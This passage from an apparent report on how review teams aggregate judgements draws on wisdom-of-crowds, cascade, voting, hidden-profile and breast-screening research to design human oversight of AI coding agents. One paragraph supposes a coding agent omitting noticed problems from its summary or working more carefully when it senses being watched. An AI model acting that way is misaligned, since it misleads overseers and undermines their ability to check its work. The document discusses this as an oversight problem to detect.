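In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property governing whether a crowd is wise. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) dispute that decentralised networks are better for every task. They argue that whether these networks do better also depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

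Suppose ten reviewers estimate how many customers a fault would overcharge, and the truth is 100. Nine say 80 and one says 2,000, so the average is 272. If one reviewer, picked at random, gets a third of the influence and the plain average gets the rest, there is a nine in ten chance that the reviewer said 80. The group's answer then becomes 208, which is closer to the truth. A dominant person usually helps here because most members are closer to the truth than the average, which one wild guess has distorted. If the estimates had been spread evenly around the truth, a dominant person would mostly have added error.

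Almaatouq and colleagues tested this idea on data from four earlier experiments, including the three described above. The four experiments had 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks in total. For each task, they calculated whether a symmetrical bell curve or a curve with a long tail of high guesses better fitted the first estimates. The better the long-tailed curve fitted, the more likely a group's average was to improve after contact. Where the bell curve fitted better, groups with contact had larger errors than groups without it.

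This may explain why the choice of measure mattered so much in the Zurich data. Contact makes wild guesses less extreme, which improves the ordinary average. The geometric mean already gives those guesses less weight, so there is less for contact to correct.

The reconciliation has weak points. It assumes that any contact makes influence less equal, because someone always talks more or gives way less, so the main analysis compares contact with no contact and counts even the four-neighbour networks as centralised. Some of the 2017 results also do not fit it well. Estimates on percentage questions showed no systematic skew, yet all seven decentralised groups that answered them improved, by 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations.

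The model also counts how often a group gets closer to the truth, but not by how much. In the tenth case of the example above, the dominant reviewer said 2,000, and the group's answer becomes 848. The average size of the error across all ten cases is 172, the same as before. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure depends on the application. An overseer who worries mainly about rare, very large mistakes would choose a different one.

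### Individuals can improve while the group gets worse

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, clear up much of the confusion with one line of algebra. The diversity prediction theorem holds before contact and again after it. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

change in average individual error = change in group error + change in diversity,

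with all errors squared, as before. If diversity falls, individuals always do better than the group does. They get worse on average only if the group's error rises by more than diversity falls.

In the earlier case, the truth is 100 and Ruth, Karim and Ingrid estimate 80, 110 and 140. Suppose they see each other's estimates and revise their own to 100, 115 and 130.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
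| Average individual error | 700 | 375 | −325 |
| Group error | 100 | 225 | +125 |
| Diversity | 600 | 150 | −450 |

The group's average has moved from 110 to 115, away from the truth, yet the typical member's estimate is now much closer to the truth. A researcher would therefore report that contact helped if they measured individual errors, but that it did harm if they measured the error of the group's average.

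To explain why a group's average moves, Pilgrim and Becker return to DeGroot's model. In that model,

change in group average = spread of first estimates × inequality of influence × correlation between influence and estimate.

The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, and the inequality of influence is the standard deviation of influence divided by its mean. The three reviewers' new average is the one they would get if Ruth had 25% of the influence, Karim 33% and Ingrid 42%. The spread is 24.5, the inequality is 0.204, and the correlation is 1 because influence rises in step with the estimates. Multiplying these three numbers gives the shift of five.

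Pilgrim and Becker use the word "calibration" for the tendency of accurate people to have more influence. In this example it is negative, because Ingrid was furthest from the truth and had the most influence. They use "herding" for the tendency of people with opinions near the average to have more influence, which is narrower than the usual meaning of moving one's answer towards what others have said, for whatever reason. Suppose the first estimates had been 80, 130 and 150, which average 120, and everyone had adopted 130 because it was the nearest to the average. The group would have moved further from the truth, and the person who said 80 would have given up the best estimate of the three. The average individual error would still have fallen, from 1,267 to 900.

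In the model, a group's average generally improves when calibration outweighs herding and gets worse when the reverse is true. Very strong calibration can also do harm, because one or two people then determine the result, and even the most accurate person may be further from the truth than the average of everyone. The model assumes that people take weighted averages of what they see. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, which tests models on the estimates of 1,421 people, suggests that they may instead move towards the most common answers. The identity about individual and group error would still hold, because it does not depend on how people behave.

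Pilgrim and Becker then reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published experiments, including the Zurich, Pennsylvania and 2017 studies. In each trial, one group answered one question. Diversity fell in 90% of trials and rose in 9%. People who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in most of the conditions where the group's average became less accurate. The exception was centralised networks whose average became less accurate, where members who changed their answers did no better than chance. The most accurate participants, judged by their answers to other questions, were also more likely to improve than to get worse.

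Pilgrim and Becker could not measure calibration or herding because their data did not show how much influence each person had. Their explanation of why some groups get worse therefore rests on the model. The finding that individuals usually become more accurate is much better supported, but a review team should interpret it carefully, because when the group's average does not change, all of the individual improvement comes from people giving up answers that differed from the rest.

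### From guessing a number to finding a fault

Overseers sometimes estimate numbers, such as how many customers a fault would affect or how likely an AI system is to fail in a given way. For such estimates, the experiments support having everyone write down a number alone, then see the others' numbers, with no one's given special prominence, and then revise. The revised average is unlikely to be much worse than the original, and it may be somewhat better.

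Looking for a fault differs from estimating a number because missed faults do not cancel out. One person's guess of 140 can offset another's of 80, but if Ruth fails to notice that the code charges customers twice, no opposite mistake by Karim can make up for it. The group can catch the fault only if someone notices it, and that person may well be an outlier.

The range reduction effect therefore bears more directly on the catch rate than any result about averages, and the later experiments do not overturn it. In the decentralised groups of 2017, the error of the average fell from 0.70 to 0.62, while the spread of estimates fell from 0.96 to 0.55. The distance between the average and the truth therefore rose from roughly 0.7 to 1.1 of the group's own standard deviations. Contact made the average more accurate but made the truth harder to find within the range of answers.

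The experiments also leave out two pressures that reviewers face. All of them collected a private answer before any contact, so nobody could use a colleague's number as a reason not to look. Looking also took little time, since a participant in the 2017 study had one minute to judge a picture, whereas properly checking a large software change may take a day. Finally, approvals are coarser than numerical estimates, which is one reason yes-or-no verdicts can produce different results.

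## Experiments in which people give yes-or-no verdicts

One group in the 2017 network experiment estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their estimates averaged 435 at first and rose to 466, closer to the truth, after they saw each other's answers. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, worked out how the same people would have voted on whether the meal contained fewer than 600 calories. The share who would have wrongly said yes rose from 74% to 84% after they saw each other's answers.

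The average and the vote can move in opposite directions because a vote depends only on which side of the line a person's guess is on. Someone who guessed 650 and then moved down towards the average would cross the line and change a correct vote to a wrong one. Someone who moved up from 300 to 400 would raise the average without changing any votes.

People who exchange numerical estimates can also agree by settling on a number in between, whereas people who vote yes or no can agree only if they all give the same verdict. Reviewers usually have to approve or reject a change, so experiments with yes-or-no answers are closer to their work than experiments in which people estimate numbers.

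### The first laboratory cascades

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model with two urns. Each urn had its own colour, which two thirds of its balls shared. The experimenters picked an urn out of sight, and participants took turns privately looking at one ball from it and announcing which urn they thought it was. They heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier balls, and they earned money for a correct guess.

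Cascades formed in most rounds where the earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to outweigh a person's own ball. If everyone reasons as the model assumes, and each ball points to the right urn two thirds of the time, one cascade in five will settle on the wrong urn.

However, people may copy without reasoning in this way. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than a correct calculation of the odds did.

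Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, found the same tendency in the combined data from 13 experiments. A person who only wants to be right should abandon their own evidence as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against it were more than 2 to 1. In Anderson and Holt's design, the third person faces odds of 2 to 1 if their ball conflicts with both earlier guesses. The average participant would therefore be on the borderline between following the others and trusting their own ball in the case that decides whether a cascade starts.

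In a comment under the same title, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that Weizsäcker had overstated people's tendency to stick with their own evidence. He had estimated the reliability of that evidence from the draws that happened to occur, although the participants knew its true reliability. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel used the true reliability and 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with his. They found that when going against their own evidence was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's figure of 44%. When following it was the better choice, they did so 92% of the time. The average participant went against their own evidence once it had about a 61% chance of being wrong.

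In the cascade model, this mild stubbornness helps everyone further down the queue. It may explain why cascades did not last in the experiments with long sequences of decisions reported in Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues' *Self-correcting information cascades*. Cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, and when a new cascade reversed the previous one, the new one was usually correct.

But this kind of recovery is easier with urns, because each new ball adds independent evidence that points to the right urn more often than not. If Karim and Ingrid both lack the training to recognise a fault, their readings of the code may be no more likely to be right than wrong.

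### Answering in turn or alone

Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, replaced the urns with questions whose answers people might know or try to judge. Participants said, for example, which of two shapes was larger, which of two paintings was by Van Gogh, or whether the French Revolution started in 1776 or 1789. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-choice questions.

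In some groups, people answered in turn and saw how many earlier people had chosen each answer. In the other groups, nobody saw anyone else's choices. The main analysis covers the 25 questions that most people got right on their own. The table uses figures from Frey and van de Rijt's appendix to show how many of those questions the majority got right in each session.

| Session in March 2017 | Without seeing others' answers | In turn, seeing earlier answers |
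|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 24 | 21 |
| 6 March | 24 | 17 |
| 7 March | 21 | 19 |
| 8 March | 22 | 21 |
| 9 March, first session | 23 | 22 |
| 9 March, second session | 23 | 19 |
| 13 March | 21 | 20 |
| 14 March | 21 | 21 |
| Total out of 200 | 179 | 160 |

When people could see the earlier answers, the number of cases without a correct majority rose from 21 to 40, but individual votes were more accurate on average.

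Yang and Grenier (2025), in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use an example of three groups of three people to show how social influence can make individual votes more accurate but majorities less accurate. If everyone answers alone, two people in each group are right, so six of the nine votes and all three majorities are correct. Suppose they answer in turn instead. In two groups, someone who is right speaks first, and all three members answer correctly. In the third, the person who is wrong speaks first and one other follows, so only one vote is correct. Seven of the nine votes are now correct, but only two of the three majorities are. The added correct votes go to groups that already had correct majorities.

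Frey and van de Rijt's second experiment ran online, with groups of 15 and 100. Groups that started badly on an easy question eventually recovered, but when the first few people got a hard question wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 people had answered.

Part of the reason may be that people give more weight to a longer record of earlier answers. In the 100-person groups, Frey and van de Rijt estimated that the odds of a correct choice among the first 50 people were about 11 times as high when all earlier answers were correct as when none were. Among the second 50, they were about 42 times as high. Participants who had a stake in the majority's answer were also more influenced by earlier answers than those who earned money only for their own.

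Results were different for questions that most people got wrong on their own. The laboratory experiment had five of these, and seeing earlier answers raised the number of correct majorities from 14 out of 40 to 23 out of 40. In the online experiment, it raised the share from 9% to 30% in groups of 100 but made no clear difference in groups of 15. A large independent group is almost certain to get such questions wrong, but a group that votes in turn may get them right if the first few voters happen to be correct and others copy them. The experiments were not designed to study such questions, and the laboratory result could be due to chance, but the online result is fairly strong evidence that copying can sometimes lead a group to the right answer when independent voting would not.

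A much larger experiment also found that bad starts persist. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. On multiple-choice questions, the most popular answer was right 72% of the time when people couldn't see each other's answers, and 67% of the time when they saw which answers were leading so far. Seeing the three most recent answers, or three from very confident people, made no significant difference. Groups that started badly recovered in those two conditions, but not when people saw the leading answers. Showing people a summary of everyone's verdicts may therefore do more harm than showing them a few individual verdicts.

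### How an exchange of votes enlarges the majority

In these experiments, people saw earlier answers before giving their own. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith had people answer first. In each of their 60 trials, a group of 20 people answered one question alone, saw how the others had voted, and then voted again. One question was whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives.

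In the 33 trials where most people were right at first, the share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 where most were wrong, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. (One group was evenly split.) Among the groups whose share of correct votes changed, every group that started with a correct majority improved, and 81% of those that started with a wrong majority got worse. In one trial, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74%.

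Becker, Guilbeault and Smith call this the crowd classification problem. It arises because people in the majority have little reason to change their vote, so most of those who switch come from the minority. People who were wrong changed their vote more often than people who were right (21% compared with 13%). In groups that estimate a number, this tendency pulls the average towards the truth, but here it was not enough to stop wrong majorities from growing.

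Exchanging numbers before the vote does not reliably solve the problem. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith used data from the Zurich, Pennsylvania and 2017 experiments to work out how people would have voted if asked whether each answer was above or below some threshold. In their model, the majority grows unless the threshold falls between the group's initial median and its later average. The model correctly predicted 79%, 76% and 84% of the outcomes in the three datasets, including those of the Pennsylvania groups, whose members could also chat.

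To see how this might happen in a review, suppose two colleagues, Omar and Lena, join Ruth, Karim and Ingrid to check the payment change. Each writes down the probability that the change contains a fault, and votes to reject it if that figure is above 50%. The change does contain a fault, and three of the five miss it. All five then see each other's figures and revise their own.

| | First figure | First vote | Revised figure | Revised vote |
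|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | Approve | 30% | Approve |
| Karim | 20% | Approve | 35% | Approve |
| Omar | 30% | Approve | 40% | Approve |
| Lena | 60% | Reject | 45% | Approve |
| Ingrid | 90% | Reject | 85% | Reject |
| Group | Average 42% | 3 to 2 for approval | Average 47% | 4 to 1 for approval |

The average has moved towards the truth, partly because Ingrid, who was closest to it, changed her figure least. But Lena has moved far enough to approve the change, so the majority for approval has grown. The group's verdict is no worse, since a majority would have approved the change anyway, but a close vote that might have prompted another look now seems fairly decisive. If the team blocks any change that a member flags, blocking this one now depends on Ingrid alone. If she also switches to approval, the group will miss a fault that two of its members had caught.

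The minority can still win if its members have enough influence. In Becker, Guilbeault and Smith's model of vote exchange, two people facing three each need, on average, more than 1.5 times the influence of each person on the other side. One person facing four needs more than four times as much. Ingrid's position is therefore much weaker once Lena has switched.

### Why the findings conflict

For questions that most people can answer, Frey and van de Rijt found that contact produced fewer correct majorities, while Becker, Guilbeault and Smith found that it strengthened the correct ones. Yang and Grenier reanalysed data from both papers and from another cascade experiment to explain the difference. In their model, the chance that a person votes correctly is

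(1 − w) × I + w × S(x).

Here, I is the chance of being right alone, w is the weight the person gives to other people's votes, and x is the share of those votes that are correct. The function S(x) is x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), which exaggerates majorities. If 60% of the other votes are correct, for example, S is 69%.

Contact can help a group recover from an unlucky start. Suppose that people would be right 70% of the time alone and give equal weight to their own judgement and other people's votes, but by bad luck only 40% of a large group are right at first. If everyone sees the result of each vote before voting again, the share who are right rises to about 50%, then 60%, then 70%, and eventually settles at 83%.

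Now suppose that people would be right only 55% of the time alone and give three quarters of the weight to others' verdicts. If more than about 47.5% of the group are right at first, the share who are right rises to 87%, but if fewer are, it falls to 17%. Yang and Grenier found signs of this split in the data from all three experiments in which people voted in turn. On questions of medium difficulty, groups tended to end up either mostly right or mostly wrong. Yang and Grenier found no such split in the data from Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, and they attribute this to the experiment having only two rounds of updating.

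When a group can settle on either of two answers, where it starts matters a great deal, and voting in turn makes a bad start more likely. If each person alone is right 55% of the time, the first to speak is wrong 45% of the time. When 20 such people vote at once, fewer than half of them are right in only 25% of cases.

Yang and Grenier conclude that voting one after another makes majorities less accurate on questions that most people would get right alone. When everyone votes at once and then revises, moderate influence among voters raises accuracy and very strong influence lowers it. All these effects reverse on questions that most people would get wrong. A team rarely knows in advance which kind of question it faces, so it cannot choose a procedure to suit each case.

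The contrast between voting in turn and voting at once is convincing, since it follows from how much depends on the first few votes. The predicted benefit of voting at once and then revising is more doubtful for reviewers. Yang and Grenier chose different weights to match each experiment. If people play majorities down instead of exaggerating them, the model predicts that contact makes majorities less accurate on easy questions, even when everyone votes at once. The model also lets people partly decide afresh in every round, so someone who was wrong may become right without learning anything new. A reviewer who has read the code and missed the dropped connection is unlikely to find it just by voting again.

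### Whether answering alone first removes the harm

One possible remedy is for reviewers to record a verdict alone, then look at the others' and revise. Frey and van de Rijt attribute the harm they found to skipping the first step, and cite recent experiments in which revising improved group decisions. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* also argues that contact helps voters, though it relies on computer simulations.

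The reply is right about cascades. If everyone has already voted, a first speaker who happens to be wrong cannot sway the others before they have thought for themselves. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith's results support this, because none of the 33 groups that began with a correct majority became less accurate.

It is wrong, however, about the minority of groups (26) that began with a wrong majority. Their members had also answered alone first, and these groups still lost correct votes on average. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a multiple-choice experiment in which people likewise answered, saw the group's answers and then revised their own. It notes that earlier studies of such methods gave mixed results, and its title suggests that the method fails on tricky questions.

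Across the 59 trials that did not start with a tie, the share of correct votes rose by about 2.4 points. Taken alone, this gain suggests that revising was worthwhile. However, when the majority had missed a fault, the exchange removed some of the votes that could have warned the team. Those cases should matter most to a team that wants to catch faults.

Answering alone protects those warnings only if the team keeps the first answers. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith recommend that groups that have to vote count independent votes. They suggest that people who must talk beforehand share facts without giving opinions. If the decision depends on a number, such as the expected cost of a fault, the group can discuss the number and use the average instead of voting. For the shop's reviewers, Lena's first flag would still count after she changed her mind, at least until someone had checked what prompted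 it.

Letting people show each other evidence may protect a correct flag better than stopping them from changing their votes. In most of these experiments, people could share only an answer or a number, so someone who knew the right answer could not prove it. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith accept that a convincing argument can overturn a majority, although they expect this to be the exception. Software faults may be such an exception, because Ingrid can cut the connection halfway through a payment and show the others that the customer pays twice.

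## Experiments in which groups search for an answer or pool what they know

Reviewers can only show each other a fault that one of them has found. Suppose one of the twelve parts of the shop's payment change contains a fault, and each reviewer has time to read only four parts. A reviewer who reads the faulty part notices the fault 80% of the time. If Ruth, Karim and Ingrid each pick four parts at random, there is a 60.6% chance that at least one of them catches the fault. The chance rises to 80% if they first agree to read different parts.

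The agreement ends their independence, and the shop benefits. If Ruth misses the fault, it probably lies outside her four parts, so Karim's chance of catching it rises from 27% to 36%. Their misses coincide less often than those of independent reviewers would. The agreement helps only because time is short. If all three could read everything, they would do better working separately, and would catch the fault 99.2% of the time, as in the first example.

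Contact becomes riskier once somebody has found something. Suppose Ruth reports a small fault in the third part, and the other two stop reading to help her with it. The team deals with that fault sooner, but nobody reaches the ninth part, where the double charge is. Researchers call this a trade-off between exploitation (using what the group has already found) and exploration (looking for something new).

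People may also search less because they expect to hear about other people's discoveries. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's mathematical model of this effect (*Experimentation in Networks*, 2022), the more connections a network has, the less information its members produce in total. Members are best off with a moderate number of connections, because they still make discoveries and also hear about other people's.

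### Why studies of well-connected groups disagree

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups working on a problem with many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. Each simulated person copied their most successful contact if that contact was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change to their own solution.

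Well-connected groups did better at first, because good solutions spread quickly. But their members soon all had the same solution and could not improve it in small steps. In poorly connected groups, people worked on different solutions for longer and eventually found better ones.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got the opposite result with real people. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16, connected in one of eight patterns, searched a map for hidden oil. Groups whose members had contact did better on average than people who searched independently. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slow ones, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a problem with features that should have favoured the slow networks.

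Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, suggest that the two studies disagree because their participants chose whom to copy in different ways. They simulated groups of 100 in ten networks, including the eight from the oil experiment. Each simulated person looked at three contacts' solutions, considered either the best or the most common one, and switched to it only if it was better than their own.

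Groups did better in slow networks when people considered copying the best solution among their contacts, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but did better in fast networks when people considered copying the most common one. A new discovery is rarely the most common solution among someone's contacts, so the second rule slows copying and leaves more time to explore. A fast network then helps by spreading good solutions that would otherwise have travelled too slowly.

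Mason and Watts's participants do seem to have favoured common solutions. They were disproportionately likely to copy a solution if two or three of their contacts had it. The explanation is plausible, but nobody knows exactly what rule the participants followed.

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better statistical models. Participants adopted a new solution only if it improved on their own, and the groups whose networks spread information more slowly consistently found better solutions.

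In all these studies, contact meant seeing other people's solutions. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 whose members could also ask each other for help. Each member's skill revealed some possible next steps that others could not see. Members could copy a contact's solution, or collaborate by keeping their own and learning what next steps their contacts could see from there.

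When members only copied, their best solution was worse than if they had all worked alone, and a fully connected group did worse than one arranged in a line, where members had contact only with their neighbours. When members only collaborated, the fully connected group did better than the line, and its best solution was also better than that of people working alone.

A team's catch rate depends more on its best member's performance than on the average. In this model, Karim would therefore do better to ask Ingrid what she would check in the code he is reading than to adopt her verdict. But collaboration left the weakest members further behind, which could matter if the team then takes a majority vote. The model also assumes that people can accurately report what their skills reveal, but Ingrid may not realise which part of her banking experience is relevant.

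### Sharing facts and sharing theories

In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) distinguish the search for facts from the search for a theory that explains them. They expected close contact to help people find facts but hinder their search for theories, and tested this on 352 people in 51 runs of a detective game.

Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to predict who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, in which country and when. Each player began with two clues and could search once a minute for more among 69 to 83 facts. Players could also pass clues to their contacts and see their contacts' current answers. They earned money for every minute they had a correct answer on record, but nobody learned during the game which answers were correct.

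Two of the four networks were clustered, meaning that a person's contacts were mostly linked to each other too. Each consisted of four tight groups of four people, with a few links between the groups. One of the two also had a central group, like a company's head office. In the third network, shortcuts between the groups replaced some of the links within them. The fourth was a ring, in which each person had two contacts who were not linked to each other.

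People in clustered positions did not search more than others, but they duplicated less in what they found and passed on. Players in the ring made roughly a fifth more searches for each different fact than players in the tight groups without a centre. But clustering reduced the number of different theories. The two clustered networks produced about 35 per run, compared with about 41 in the other two. People in clustered positions also copied more of their contacts' answers, and those answers were more likely to be wrong.

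The tight groups without a centre still earned the most. The first time they played the first puzzle, their 16 members together earned about $3.92 a minute, 36 cents more than the network with shortcuts and 66 cents more than the ring. Finding the facts evidently mattered more in this game than having a wide range of theories, though Shore and colleagues warn that the opposite could hold for other problems. The result about copying wrong answers is less secure than the one about earnings, because it compares individuals in different positions, and whole networks did not differ significantly in such copying.

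They advise sharing raw information widely during the fact-finding stage but keeping working theories private. Ruth could tell the others which parts she had read and what happened when she ran them, without saying whether she thought the change was sound. The team could then divide the work without hearing her verdict. The separation can't be complete, because people's theories guide which facts they look for. If Ruth reports six tests of the refund code and none of the retry code, the others can guess that she is more worried about the refund code.

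### Contact with breaks

A team can also vary contact over time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map and back to the start. Each person had 17 attempts, one per round, of up to 50 seconds each. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes and their lengths in every round after the first. In others, they saw them only every third round, starting with the fourth, and in the rest they never saw them.

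| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% of trials | 21.4 |
| Intermittent | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route more often than those with constant contact, and the difference was statistically significant once Bernstein and colleagues controlled for map difficulty and individual ability. The average route was about equally good in both kinds of group and worse among people who worked alone.

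However, the difference between intermittent contact and none was small enough to be due to chance. Breaks protected groups from the harm that constant contact did to their best answer, but the experiment does not show that people who meet occasionally are more likely to find the best answer than people who never meet. For a team that cares mainly about its catch rate, this supports intermittent contact less strongly than the paper's title suggests.

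People in constant contact often got close to the shortest route but then tended to stop exploring. They were within a few changes of it in 18.5% of rounds, compared with 10.6% for people with intermittent contact. But from there, they improved their route only 2.9% of the time, while people with intermittent contact did so 8.9% of the time. With intermittent contact, even the person in the lead improved most in the rounds when they could see the others' routes. A longer route could still contain a correct stretch that the leader's route lacked, and after two rounds apart the others' routes differed enough to be useful.

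Bernstein and colleagues also ran trials in which people could reload their own best earlier route with one click. This improved the average route but reduced the number of different routes by 20% to 29%. In these trials, all three kinds of group found the shortest route 38% to 39% of the time. A person's own earlier answer can therefore narrow the search much as a colleague's can. A reviewer who starts every session from last week's notes may search too narrowly even without contact with other reviewers.

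### When each member knows a different part

Sometimes a group already has all the facts it needs, but no single member has them all. Psychologists call this a hidden profile when the facts each person has point to the wrong choice, while all the facts together point to the right one.

Suppose the three reviewers all know three reasons to approve the payment change: it passed the automated tests, the coding agent describes it as safe, and a similar change caused no trouble last year. They also all know one reason to worry, that the payment code has failed before. Each reviewer has one more concern that the other two don't know about.

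| Reviewer | Reasons to approve | Reasons to worry | What only this reviewer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 2 | The connection sometimes drops after the bank takes the money |
| Karim | 3 | 2 | The code tries again whenever no confirmation arrives |
| Ingrid | 3 | 2 | The bank accepts the same charge twice |
| All three together | 3 | 4 | |

If the reviewers only count reasons, each will approve the change. Together they have four reasons to worry and only three to approve, and their three private facts combined prove that some customers will pay twice. A vote without discussion would be unanimous and wrong, even though the reviewers were never in contact and none of them made a mistake with the facts they had. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses the same three-against-two pattern to explain the original experiment.

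Stasser and Titus (*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, 1985) asked groups to choose among candidates for student government president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was split so that each member's share favoured a weaker candidate, groups rarely chose the best one (Collins, *Group deliberation*). Stasser and Titus argued that discussion tends to concentrate on facts that everyone already has or that support people's existing preferences.

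Probability explains part of this. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know will come up 78.4% of the time, because any of them can raise it, but a fact that only one knows will come up 40% of the time. All three private facts will come up only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). Even if each reviewer mentioned 80% of what they knew, the team would have all three pieces of the double-charge problem only 51.2% of the time.

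*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large difference. Groups with a hidden profile, where the facts needed to find the right answer are split among members, were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members had all the information. These figures show how much is lost when facts are split, but not that discussion is worse than voting separately. People who vote separately on a hidden profile are almost bound to be wrong, so even a poor discussion gives them a better chance.

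In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three chose one of two professors as the nominee for a teaching award. They talked more about shared facts, but only how much they discussed unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions. A team that spends its meeting agreeing that the tests passed may therefore do no direct harm, but it loses time in which Ingrid could have talked about the bank.

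### Whether one person's discovery persuades the group

A reviewer who has a crucial fact may find it easier to raise among people they know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a mystery to solve and varied how well the members knew each other. Groups in which at least two members knew each other were the most likely to identify the right suspect when each person had unique clues, but groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. The researchers found that strangers tended to combine their opinions, whereas people who knew each other pooled their information. This suggests that familiarity helps a review team most when its members have different expertise.

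A team can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option the group prefers. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. It cautions that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. This is a serious limitation for reviewers, because a devil's advocate can question the evidence for approval but cannot supply a fact that only another reviewer knows.

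Even when a group shares every fact, it may reach the wrong answer, because people tend to give more weight to facts that fit their first opinion. Experiments that isolated this tendency found that it would make almost half of groups fail even if they exchanged all the relevant information. If Karim has already decided that the change is safe, he may treat the fact that the bank accepts duplicate charges as a minor detail.

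His first opinion matters less if the fault is demonstrable, meaning that whoever finds it can prove it to the others. In the route experiment, the screen showed the length of every route, so nobody had to be persuaded that a shorter one was better. In the detective game, nobody could check an answer, and some people who had the right answer replaced it with a contact's wrong one. The choice between student candidates was also a matter of judgement, since people could reasonably disagree about how much each quality should count.

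The double charge is hard to find but easy to demonstrate, because Ingrid can reproduce it. Once reviewers have finished searching, they can discuss flags for faults like this with little risk, because a correct flag will usually survive the discussion and a test may clear up a false alarm. Discussion during the search is still risky, because nobody can demonstrate a fault that nobody has found, and no test can prove that the whole change is free of faults.

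Overseers of AI systems also have to judge matters that are much harder to demonstrate. Suppose Ingrid suspects that the coding agent left problems it noticed out of its summary, or that it works more carefully when it has signs that someone is watching. Her only evidence may be a few odd passages, each of which could have an innocent explanation. Her colleagues' response will then depend much more on their first opinions and on how much they trust her, so she is more likely to give way even if she is right.

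## Records of professional review in medicine, drug approval and science

A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) can't immediately prove to a colleague that it is cancer. Proof takes further tests, and if both reviewers miss a tumour, nobody may find out for years. In this respect, breast screening resembles the harder parts of AI oversight more than most laboratory tasks do. Screening programmes also record what both reviewers decided and which women turned out to have cancer.

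### Breast screening in England

In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group arbitrates. At some screening centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision. At others the second reader is blinded, and the software shows only "Entered" in place of the decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared the two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women and 43 centres. The second reader was blinded for 34% of the women.

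The table shows how often the second reader recalled a woman of average age attending her first screening. The figures come from a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and between centres.

| First reader's decision | Sighted second reader recalls her | Blinded second reader recalls her |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| Clear | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers who could see the first reader's decision apparently copied some recalls but did not copy decisions to clear a woman. A likely reason is that first readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns almost nothing from seeing another clearance, whereas a recall is a strong hint that there is something to see.

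In England, when the two readers agree, their decision usually stands without arbitration. For every 1,000 women the first reader recalls, a sighted second reader will agree with about 49 more of the recalls than a blinded one would, and most of those 49 women will miss an arbitration that might have spared them further tests. The recall rates after arbitration fit this explanation, at 4.16% of women with sighted second readers and 3.96% with blinded ones. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 20.6% with sighted readers and 22.1% with blinded ones. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 96.68% with sighted readers and 96.89% with blinded ones.

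Blinding made no clear difference to how many cancers the readers caught. The matching recall rates of 2.32% and 2.33% are weak evidence of this, because most women whom a second reader recalls after a first "clear" are healthy. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch series of 99,013 screenings in which only 82 of 612 such women had cancer. If the share is similar in England, sighted readers could overlook one in ten of the cancers that blinded readers would have caught, and their recall rate after a "clear" would fall only from 2.33% to 2.30%, which is far too small a change to detect.

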